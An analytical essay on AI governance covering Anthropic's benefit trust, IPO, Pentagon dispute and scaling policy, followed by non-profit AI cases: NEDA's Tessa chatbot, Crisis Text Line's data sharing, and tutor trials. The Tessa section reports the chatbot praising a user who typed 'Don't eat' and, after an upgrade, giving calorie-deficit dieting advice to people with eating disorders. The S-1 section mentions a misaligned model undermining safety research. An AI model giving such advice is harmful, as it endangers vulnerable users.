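The charity that controls OpenAI owns about a quarter of the company, so it gains financially when the company's value rises. Anthropic tried to avoid that conflict of interest by letting a trust with no financial stake choose most of its directors. Former OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. It sells its Claude models mainly to businesses, and its shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026. The trust's record is hard to judge because the directors it had chosen seem to have been one short of a majority when the company made each of its most revealing decisions of 2026.

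### What the law asks of the directors

Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Because it is a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors must balance that purpose against other interests, including those of shareholders. Anthropic tells investors this on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

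Delaware law does not set how much weight directors must give each interest, so a board could balance them properly whether it held back a model for six months or released it on schedule. Directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so humanity, the intended beneficiary, cannot sue. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest.

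Listing has made it much easier for shareholders to sue over the balance. While Anthropic was private, they needed a 2% stake, which would be worth $30 billion at the offering price. Now they need only $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000, which a few long-serving employees could probably manage. Courts would still apply the forgiving test that protected MPower's directors, and investors who thought Anthropic too cautious could also sue.

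Listing also exposes the company to suits by investors it has misled. If Anthropic exaggerated its safety testing and the share price fell when the truth came out, the resulting suits could be expensive. Such suits protect investors' money, but they also give the company a financial reason to describe its safety work accurately.

### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which gives it the right to elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors but no claim on profits. Anthropic designed the trust for five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms. The existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to the Future of Life Institute.

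Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust. Other trustees in 2026 included Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. Anthropic has also announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. None of them made a career in technical AI research. Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees, did, but he left in 2024 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's S-1 filing closely, concluded that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

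Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, which Frazier thought could preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Both seem possible at once, because founders are likely to pick people who share their view of the mission and who may find it hard to tell them they have strayed from it.

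The Trust's power is also indirect. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, although *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions. The trustees can advise and replace directors. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to notify them in advance of certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which gave them time to act through the board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself. Frazier had seen no rule requiring Anthropic's managers to leave such a decision even to the board.

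The Trust's board majority has also been fragile. The Trust filled its fourth seat in April 2026 with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Another Trust-appointed director, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous analyst loops (2026). That left three directors from the Trust and three others, with Dario Amodei, as chief executive, able to break a tie. The trustees could have avoided the even split by filling the empty seat.

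### The shareholders' override

A supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's designers called this "a kind of failsafe" in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The required share rises over time because the designers expected commitment to matter more as the technology grew more powerful. As of early October 2026, Anthropic had not published the trust agreement containing the details.

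Fortune (2026), reporting on the law professor Jesse Fried's view of the structure before the listing, called this power a "kill switch". It makes the company a safer investment, since trustees who behaved wildly could not ruin it, but it is also the obvious weak point for anyone relying on the Trust to resist investors. The power can restrain trustees even if shareholders never use it, because trustees who know about it may avoid provoking them.

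The listing changed who can threaten the Trust. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no vote. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, no matter how many Class A shares Anthropic issues later. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which carry votes on only a few questions.

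| Question | Who decides | What outside investors can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who fills four of the seven board seats? | The Trust | Nothing directly |
| Who fills the other three? | Voting shareholders, among whom the founders have 50.1% | Win only with the founders' votes |
| Does a shareholder proposal pass? | The same voters | The same |
| When does a model come out? | Managers, under the board's supervision | Sell their shares, or sue |
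| Can anyone overrule the Trust? | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Not enough without the founders |

If a majority of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes generally follow the way Class A holders voted. A serious disagreement among the seven founders could therefore give public investors the deciding vote.

Outside investors lost formal power in the listing, and the founders' votes now decide the one board seat those investors used to fill. This protects the Trust from impatient shareholders better than the old failsafe did, but leaves it more exposed to the founders, whom it was also meant to supervise. If Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the Trust's directors thought dangerous, they could outvote him, but he could then ask his co-founders and staff to overrule the Trust. The staff would probably side with him, as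 OpenAI's staff did with Sam Altman in 2023.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have left and the Class F share is gone, the board will split into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. Replacing most of the board would then take at least two annual elections. Until then, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, so the committee that nominates directors doesn't have to be fully independent. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. A separate safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both hold board seats that the Trust fills.

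### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above its expected range (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, and the shares rose on November 19, their first day of trading on Nasdaq (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). In June, Axios had suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to pay less (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). If it did, the effect was too small to prevent a record sale. Investors may have accepted that the mission would cost them money, or expected that it wouldn't.

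Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to an amended filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026). Mowshowitz nevertheless considers the company profitable, because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. A company can do this while running an operating loss, because the loss can include costs that use no cash, such as shares given to staff. A much larger reported loss of about $80 billion came from the accounting for notes that convert into Anthropic shares. As the shares rose in value, so did the amount the company owed on paper.

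Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the offering, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Some of its financing also gives it a reason to move quickly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the attached contracts, Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The Broadcom notes cover rent on chips, and their interest compounds instead of being paid in cash, so a debt on those terms would grow by more than half in five years. A board deciding whether to delay a major model would have to consider these commitments and financing terms, even if no shareholder complained.

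Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page S-1 filing to risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the warning that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that Claude does a growing share of its coding and safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. It added that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophe. This would be an extreme case of Shavell's problem of limited assets, in which a company cannot pay for all the harm it causes.

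These warnings are weak evidence of how Anthropic would behave. A company is harder to sue over a risk it has disclosed, so even a reckless company would have reason to disclose it. Mowshowitz thought the filing understated both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also noted that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails. This gives investors a reason to want the work done fast.

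### The Pentagon's demand

The clearest case of Anthropic giving up money came in February 2026. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The department also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which can stop defence contractors from using Claude in their military work.

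The contract was worth at most 0.6% of what Anthropic earned in the first nine months of the year. The designation could cost the company far more. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts. A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

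*Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, attributes the refusal partly to corporate structure. OpenAI can present a military contract as income for the good works of the charity that controls it. Anthropic's Trust receives no income, so Anthropic has to justify each contract by its mission alone. Eldar and Ørberg also note that shareholders did not use the failsafe, which suggests that they keep it for emergencies.

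This is a good account of why the refusal was easy to justify, but it does not establish that the structure caused the refusal. The Trust did not fill its fourth seat until April, two months after the refusal. An ordinary company's board could also have refused, arguing that customers would distrust a supplier of surveillance tools. OpenAI, which is also a PBC and is controlled by a non-profit, negotiated safety limits with the department too, so the two companies' terms may differ less than their reputations do.

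Anthropic's leadership best explains the decision. The company's legal form made it safer for directors to support, and nobody with the power to reverse it wanted to. Customers are a more plausible influence than they first appear, since Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart within days of the dispute. Many AI researchers would also have disliked working on the two uses that Anthropic ruled out. But the company's leaders could not have known that the public would approve, and the threat to its sales to defence contractors was immediate.

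### The revised scaling policy

In the same week, Anthropic weakened its best-known safety promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The third version, which took effect on February 24, 2026, no longer commits Anthropic to do this regardless of what others do. It separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and adds published safety plans and regular risk reports.

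Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that unilateral promises made little sense while rivals were racing ahead.

Gan's model of a race among three developers only partly supports this. In the model, slowing down alone isn't worthwhile for a developer, but it still lowers the risk of catastrophe, whereas Anthropic argued that a lone pause could leave the world less safe. The model's developers start out equal and do not influence each other's safety practices. If Anthropic's example does make its rivals more careful, its absence would do more harm than the model accounts for. However, every developer can make the same claim about itself, and a company worth $1.5 trillion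 has a strong financial incentive to believe it.

Competition and the founders' view of it explain the change, and Anthropic's structure had little effect. Under the policy, the board approved changes after consulting the Trust, which had no veto. *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) reports that the new version lets the Trust request an outside review of the risk reports. Customers had no reason to object, because a business that buys Claude wants the next model soon and would bear little of the harm from a catastrophe.

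*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers what could still make Anthropic postpone a training run, and rules out the scaling policy, customers, the partners who finance its computing, and the public as part-owner, leaving only the Trust. This may be too pessimistic about the partners, who could cut off Anthropic's chips for their own reasons, though none has an obvious interest in a pause.

### Evaluators inside the company

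In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit evaluator, much the same access as its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

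Even with the Trust, part-time trustees and directors learn about a model mostly from the people who want to release it, whereas METR's staff can examine it themselves. But unlike bank examiners, who work for an authority that can fine or close a bank, METR needs Anthropic's permission to stay. Its reports can only embarrass the company or inform someone with more power.

The decision cost Anthropic little revenue. The main risk was an unwelcome report just as the company was about to sell shares, so it deserves credit for the timing. The White House Accord had already committed Anthropic to hire an outside auditor, but giving six people such broad access goes further than the accord requires. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic will admit evaluators on its own initiative but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Admitting evaluators costs the company much less than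 slowing down, so leaders who care about safety could commit to it without asking much of investors.

### Shares for a public fund

Anthropic also promised 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*, report that AI companies present such plans as a response to the disruption AI may cause to people's work. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into the fund, worth about $70 billion at the offering price. The seven founders separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion, but the filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*).

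PBC status probably mattered more here than in the other three decisions. Delaware courts expect an ordinary company's gifts to be reasonable in size, and shareholders might well challenge one of $70 billion. A PBC's directors have a much better defence because they must weigh the interests of everyone the company affects. But the law only permitted the gift, and the motivation seems to have come from the founders. Public anxiety about jobs also gave them a commercial reason, because a company that people resent may face harsher laws.

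The fund compensates people for some of the effects of AI, but it does not make Claude safer. The compensation grows with Anthropic's share price, so a charity that relied on the fund would lose money if Anthropic held back a profitable model, much as the OpenAI Foundation would if OpenAI did. Giving shares away need not mean giving up votes, since Rijo found that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities. The founders have 50.1% of the general votes, though their pledge implies that they own about $140 billion of stock, or roughly 9% of the company.

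### The AI Now Institute's comparison

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, published a less charitable assessment on the day the shares began trading. The assessment, by Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compared three companies that profess similar missions under different structures. Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI moved from a charity to a capped-profit company to a PBC, and Anthropic combines a PBC with a trust. Lévesque examined the companies' conduct to see whether structure made a difference and concluded that all three follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

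Her explanation is that frontier AI needs so much capital that a company must keep investors happy regardless of its charter. OpenAI's history and the revised scaling policy fit this explanation well. Alphabet fits it less well, because it can fund much of its AI work from advertising profits. If Alphabet behaves like the other two companies, the need to raise money cannot be the whole reason, and competition for customers and staff may matter as much.

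"Any tensions" is also too strong. Anthropic took a financial risk in its dispute with the Pentagon, and it gave up advertising income when it promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. As a sceptic could argue, both decisions may have been investments in a reputation for trustworthiness that attracts business customers. But if every costly decision counts as a hidden attempt to make money, no conduct could count against the conclusion. A fairer test would be how Anthropic acts when caution is expensive and no outsider will ever find out, but the public record contains no such cases.

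The comparison is also limited because it covers only three companies, which differ in age, size, leadership and customers as well as in structure. Following OpenAI through its changes in structure helps, because it shows the same organisation under different forms, but OpenAI's revenue and rivals also grew over those years. Structure could therefore still have a modest effect that this method could not detect, even if the three firms show no difference.

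Lévesque ends with ways to enforce the missions, which are badly needed in Anthropic's case. Anthropic was never a charity, so the attorneys general could not extract promises from it as they did from OpenAI. The Trust's designers let the company and groups of large, long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement, so the trustees answer to the people whose influence they are supposed to offset. A legislature could change this by giving a public official the right to sue a large AI company that neglects its stated public benefit. But a judge could enforce little in a mission as broad as humanity's long-term benefit. A specific promise, such as an outside test before every major release, would be much easier to enforce.

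### Why founders choose such structures

Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, reaches a similar conclusion by examining the logic of these arrangements. Their founders want to shield decisions about AI from investors who would put returns first, so they change up to three standard features of a start-up: who controls it, how much its owners can earn, and what kind of legal entity it is. Weiss asks whether each change makes the company more careful, and whether it drives away the money and staff the company needs.

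He argues that control depends on more than votes and board seats. Whoever supplies cash, computing or expertise can influence even trustees who care only about the public, because the trustees may give in rather than let the company fail, as OpenAI's board learned in 2023. Google's revenue targets give it some of the same leverage over Anthropic, although a company with more than $100 billion in the bank is harder to pressure than most start-ups.

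Weiss also doubts that disinterested outsiders make better decisions. Some unsafe releases happen because managers put profit first, but others happen because nobody understood the danger, and outsiders usually know less than the founders. This objection applies to a trust of bankers, judges and health experts if its members rely on their own judgment of a model, but less so if they mainly choose good directors and insist on hearing from people like METR's staff.

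He thinks caps on profit have different faults. A technology company may invest in an AI start-up to get early access to its models or to sell it computing power, and a cap on dividends and share gains does not limit either benefit. Owners who have little more to gain may also become less willing to accept a loss now for a later benefit, and spending on safety often requires this trade-off. Anthropic has no cap, so this part of the analysis concerns OpenAI's old structure.

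Weiss thinks founders overestimate the risk that shareholders will sue a careful board, because directors of ordinary companies already have wide legal latitude and start-up investors seldom sue for fear of hurting their reputations. He is right about most decisions, but he gives too little weight to cases like the gift to the Public Benefit Fund, since $70 billion is hard to justify as a routine investment in goodwill. His warning that unusual structures deter investors has also not held up for Anthropic, though the largest share sale on record is weak evidence of what a small start-up with the same charter could raise.

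### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

Elon Musk's xAI shows how little PBC status means without anyone to defend it. According to the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, xAI registered in Nevada as an ordinary company in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a PBC, that April. Its stated purpose was to have a material positive impact on society and the environment. It ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it, but still described itself as a benefit corporation when it joined a lawsuit against OpenAI that November, and again in court as late as May 2025. The change became widely known only in August 2025.

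For more than a year, then, outsiders who thought xAI had a legal duty to consider the public were wrong, and apparently nothing in its conduct showed otherwise. A benefit corporation could have released the same image tool that later produced the wave of sexualised Grok images, and the women in the pictures could not have sued its directors for failing to balance their interests. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the change of status for the images.

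Anthropic could not drop its public benefit status so quietly. Amending the charter normally requires approval by the board, where the Trust fills most of the seats, and then a shareholder vote, in which the founders have the majority. As a listed company, Anthropic would also have to tell the public. But if the Trust's directors and the founders both wanted the change, other shareholders could not outvote them.

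## Non-profit services: an eating-disorder chatbot, a crisis line and a school tutor

A charity that uses AI to serve the public usually has no shareholders, so its trustees avoid the conflict that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic tried to manage. They still have to find money, and few charities can afford to build their own AI. One eating-disorder charity relied on a company that ran its chatbot for free, and the chatbot gave dieting advice after the company upgraded it. A crisis line shared its users' conversations with a company it had founded, hoping for income. Both charities ended these arrangements within days of public criticism, and they lost little by doing so because neither arrangement had earned them any money.

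### How researchers built and tested Tessa

The chatbot Tessa began as a cheaper way to deliver Student Bodies, an online course for women at risk of an eating disorder. The course worked better when a person moderated it, but moderators cost too much to reach large numbers. With funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, the researchers behind the course turned it into eight text conversations for Tessa to deliver. A company called X2AI, which later became Cass, supplied the software.

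People wrote all of Tessa's replies in advance, so it could not make up advice, but a reply could still be wrong for what a user had typed. Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, describe a user who answered a question about healthy eating goals with "Don't eat". Tessa congratulated the user on their hard work. The team found such faults by reading about 52,000 comments from 2,409 users, and rewrote the replies. This took seven reviewers no more than 60 hours in total over six months, plus eight one-hour meetings. They advised anyone running such a chatbot to keep reading transcripts after finishing it, because later changes could introduce new faults.

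In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues then randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to use Tessa or join a waiting list, and followed them for six months. HMP Global Learning Network reported that concerns about weight and body image fell more in the Tessa group at both three and six months. This is good evidence that Tessa was better than nothing, but the trial did not compare it with a leaflet or a human moderator. The trial also tested Tessa for prevention, not treatment. During development, the team had excluded women who appeared to have an eating disorder and given them details of other services, including NEDA's helpline.

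### The upgrade and the withdrawal

Tessa opened to the public in February 2022, according to Entrepreneur. That year Cass upgraded its systems and added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI, which composes new replies instead of choosing from a list. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) gives both sides' accounts of what followed.

| Date | Event | Who knew |
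|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Tessa tells the head of another eating-disorder charity to choose "healthy" snacks over "unhealthy" ones | NEDA and Cass, which removes the wording |
| Early 2023 | The generative feature gives an answer outside NEDA's guidelines | Cass, which says NEDA reported it; NEDA's chief executive says she does not know which incident this was |
| March 31, 2023 | NEDA tells volunteers that it will close the helpline and "pivot" to AI, including Tessa | Helpline volunteers |
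| Late May 2023 | Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who has had an eating disorder, asks Tessa for help and gets dieting advice | Maxwell, who sends NEDA screenshots and posts about it |
| May 30, 2023 | NEDA announces that it has taken Tessa down | The public |

Tessa had advised Maxwell to lose one or two pounds a week, eat no more than 2,000 calories a day and keep a daily deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories. This advice is ordinary on a diet website, but it can worsen an eating disorder. Gizmodo reported that a psychologist who tried Tessa got similar answers, and that outsiders could not tell how many of its roughly 2,500 users had received such advice.

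Michiel Rauws, who founded Cass, said the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said nobody had told NEDA about it and NEDA would have refused. In a statement to Cheddar News, the charity said Cass had agreed to run the programme with "zero opportunity for generative programming". Both accounts could be partly true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms and nobody at NEDA realised what this one did. It is just as worrying that apparently nobody had a complete record of what Tessa could tell people. Rauws said the snack advice came from the script, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the original team, said her team had not written it.

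*Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* argues that Tessa was never purely scripted, because it used AI to judge whether a user's message was positive or negative. Chan and colleagues had also called it a hybrid. The earlier AI only chose between replies that people had written, but the upgraded system could write its own, including one with a calorie target.

### Why nobody caught it sooner

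Cass ran Tessa for free, which helped NEDA, a charity with little money, but limited its leverage because it could not threaten to stop paying. Cass would have earned nothing from maintaining an old version of its software for one client. A large hospital chain with a paid contract could probably have demanded advance notice of changes.

A shortage of money does not fully explain the failure. At a hypothetical $50 an hour, reading transcripts at the rate the researchers did would cost about $6,000 a year, plus meetings. Most national charities could afford that, and it is much less than the $50,000 test in the earlier example of a charity's chatbot. Testing Tessa after each upgrade would have been cheaper still. Maxwell's opening question was how Tessa supported people with eating disorders, which a staff member could have asked in a minute.

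It seems more likely that people trusted Tessa too much. It came from respected psychologists, had done well in a randomised trial and carried the name of a charity for people with eating disorders. But the trial had tested the scripted version, and its results did not necessarily apply to the upgraded one. A deployer can reduce this risk with a contract that requires notice of every change, lets the deployer keep the old version, and specifies a fixed set of test questions to rerun before each update.

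NEDA also increased the risk by closing the helpline, whose staff had voted to unionise. Thompson later said that the closure and the use of Tessa were separate decisions and that NEDA had not meant to suggest a chatbot could offer the same human connection. But her March email to volunteers presented Tessa as part of the change. Tessa, a course for women at risk, was now likely to attract people who were already ill, and they would lose the helpline to which its designers had referred such people.

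### A scripted chatbot in Canada

In a newer deployment, Canada's National Eating Disorder Information Centre offered JEM, a scripted chatbot developed at Monash University in Australia, on its website from September 2024. JEM provides information and short exercises, such as mindful breathing. If it cannot match a message to a written answer, its reply states this, suggests using the buttons and lists crisis services. Phrases that suggest a risk of suicide also bring up crisis contacts.

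*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,332 sessions in Canada over six months, with no adverse events reported by users. Even if users had reported every harmful session, the sample is small enough that the true rate could be as high as about one in 440. Users would probably not have reported them all, because JEM is anonymous and nobody monitors its conversations. The 108 Canadians who completed the main survey rated their satisfaction at 79 out of 100 on average, but people upset by a chatbot may be less likely to finish its survey. The researchers, who include JEM's developers, acknowledge that they did not assess every safety outcome.

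JEM also depends on a company's technology, Google's Dialogflow, to interpret users' questions. A fault in Dialogflow could send someone to the wrong script, but it could not write a diet plan. The safety of scripts comes with stiffer conversations, and people who find JEM too limited may turn to a general chatbot with fewer restrictions.

### Crisis Text Line and the company it founded

Crisis Text Line, an American charity launched in 2013, lets people in distress text trained volunteers for free. When there are too few volunteers, software analyses incoming messages so that people at the greatest physical risk get an answer first. The charity's board was looking for a steadier income. danah boyd (2022), a founding board member, explains in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* that grantmakers always wanted charities to find other sources of money. Large technology companies were sending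 the charity people in crisis, often without paying anything towards the extra work.

Crisis Text Line's board rejected offers to buy the charity's data. It also decided against billing insurers, who wanted the data too and did not cover many of the people who texted. But volunteers kept saying that their training was useful at work, so the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, proposed selling training to businesses. The board let her start a separate for-profit company, Loris.ai. She ran both organisations, and the charity kept a large stake in Loris and the right to a board seat. In an old post quoted by Truth or Fiction, Crisis Text Line called itself the majority shareholder and described Loris as "a new path to sustainability" for non-profits.

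The charity gave Loris controlled access to conversations after removing identifying details. According to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*, Loris used them to develop AI that helps customer service agents understand the sentiment in a chat. Some directors hoped that dividends or a sale of the shares would fund the crisis line. boyd instead voted for Loris because teaching more people to handle distress might reduce the need for a crisis line.

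The arrangement became a scandal on January 28, 2022, when Politico published Levine's *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions*. The charity's terms of service allowed the sharing, but boyd had long accepted that nobody in crisis reads such terms, and she wrote that agreeing to them is not consent. EPIC argued that using these messages commercially was unethical, however thoroughly the charity had anonymized them.

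Crisis Text Line also used conversations to train its own counsellors without asking each person. boyd defended this because it helps the next person who texts. That argument is fairly strong, but it is much weaker when the conversations are used to build customer service software, because the benefit to people in crisis then depends on the company making a profit and the charity receiving some of it.

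WIRED's *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line’s Data Sharing* asked whether people would keep texting if the charity told them plainly about the commercial use of their data. Privacy affects safety here because people who don't trust the line may not contact it. Crisis Text Line had handled nearly 10 million conversations by January 2025, an average of roughly 850,000 a year. If distrust kept away one person in a hundred, the line would lose about 8,500 conversations a year. To make up for that loss, the income from Loris would have to do more good than those conversations would have done.

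Trust in the charity had also protected the arrangement from scrutiny. In its defence, the charity quoted a 2018 letter in which EPIC called it "a model steward of personal data". But The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company* (2022) reports EPIC's explanation that it had based those words on a discussion about sharing data with academics and had not carried out a technical review.

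Crisis Text Line at first accused Politico of leaving out information. According to Vice, it ended the data sharing on January 31 after a request from the Federal Communications Commission. It also asked Loris to delete the data it had received. Trujillo (2025), the charity's later chief executive, wrote in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that the charity cut all ties with Loris that year and never gained financially from sharing the data. She also said Loris had not accessed any data since early 2020.

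The board had frozen the agreement after a change of leadership in 2020 but put off a final decision until 2022, because staff had raised problems that seemed more urgent. That was a defensible choice for a volunteer board with limited time, but it left the agreement in place until a journalist wrote about it. boyd now says she would not vote for Loris again. The ban on paying profits to owners did not prevent the agreement, because a charity may still own part of a company that has other investors, as OpenAI's charity does.

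### A school tutor that students rarely used

A non-profit's AI can also be fairly safe and still do little good. Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons, got early access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and launched a tutor called Khanmigo in 2023. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and is supposed to withhold answers. An earlier experiment supports this design. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it, while a version limited to guidance avoided this harm.

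In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo during daily remedial mathematics sessions. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which often included other practice software.

Scores rose by about 0.06 standard deviations per school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The gain was 0.08 in the second year, and the researchers estimate 0.14 for students who took part for that whole year. These gains resemble those from Khan Academy without AI. Khanmigo may have added little because students hardly used it:

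- 96% of students sent it at least one message.
- The median student used it on only a third of the days they practised.
- The median student used it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.
- Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

In January 2026, Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically on the exercise page, but this did not detectably change how often students wrote to it. The trial cannot separate Khanmigo's effect from that of the practice exercises, because students in the chosen grades received both. Foundations and public research bodies paid for the study. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, says his organisation did not design or run it. He had already told Chalkbeat that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students.

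### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

Google's tutor produced a larger gain in a very different setting. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half the 48 mathematics classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Scores in these classes rose 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49. Students who were already good at mathematics gained most. Google helped run the trial of its own product, but it registered the analysis in advance and hired an outside firm to write and administer the tests.

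| | Tennessee | Sierra Leone |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor's operator | Khan Academy, a non-profit | Google, a company |
| Students | Behind in mathematics | Ordinary classes in grades 7 and 8 |
| How they used the tutor | Alone, mostly when they chose to ask | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned around it |
| Average time | 11 hours of practice in the second year, much of it without the tutor | 15 hours over the trial |
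| Comparison group | Remedial teaching, often with other software | Standard mathematics lessons |
| Gain | 0.06 to 0.08 over a school year | 0.26 over about eight weeks |

Each trial compared a tutor with the teaching its own students would otherwise have had, not with the other tutor, so the last row does not show that companies make better tutors. The teachers' role alone could explain much of the difference, since students in Sierra Leone did not have to decide for themselves to ask for help. A fair comparison would randomly assign both tutors to similar classes with the same lesson plans. Even that would compare only two products, and Khanmigo launched on an OpenAI model, so its results partly reflect a company's work. Neither trial was designed to test safety, such as how the tutor responds to a child who mentions self-harm.

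### What changes without investors

Khan Academy has responded to low use by redesigning Khanmigo to take part throughout students' practice. A company that charged schools the same flat fee, about $15 per student per year, might do the same to win renewals. But Sal Khan could call his product a non-event without worrying about a share price, although donors and schools may have heard him.

Having no investors probably also helped Crisis Text Line keep relying on human counsellors. When the idea of automating some conversations came up at a board meeting, boyd opposed it outright and the board agreed. A company that paid its counsellors would have had a strong financial reason to automate, because its wage bill would grow with every conversation.

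A charity can also justify ending a product because it no longer serves the mission. NEDA withdrew Tessa less than 24 hours after receiving Maxwell's screenshots. Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s about 13 months after the first lawsuit over a teenager's death. This comparison is too favorable to NEDA, because Tessa was a small, free service, while Character.AI was giving up part of its main business. A harder test would be whether a charity would withdraw a product that brought in most of its donations.

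The same freedom allowed NEDA to close its helpline after more than 20 years. Tens of thousands of people used it each year, but they were not paying customers and had no vote on the board. After NEDA also took Tessa offline, it could offer them an online screening tool and a map of other services.

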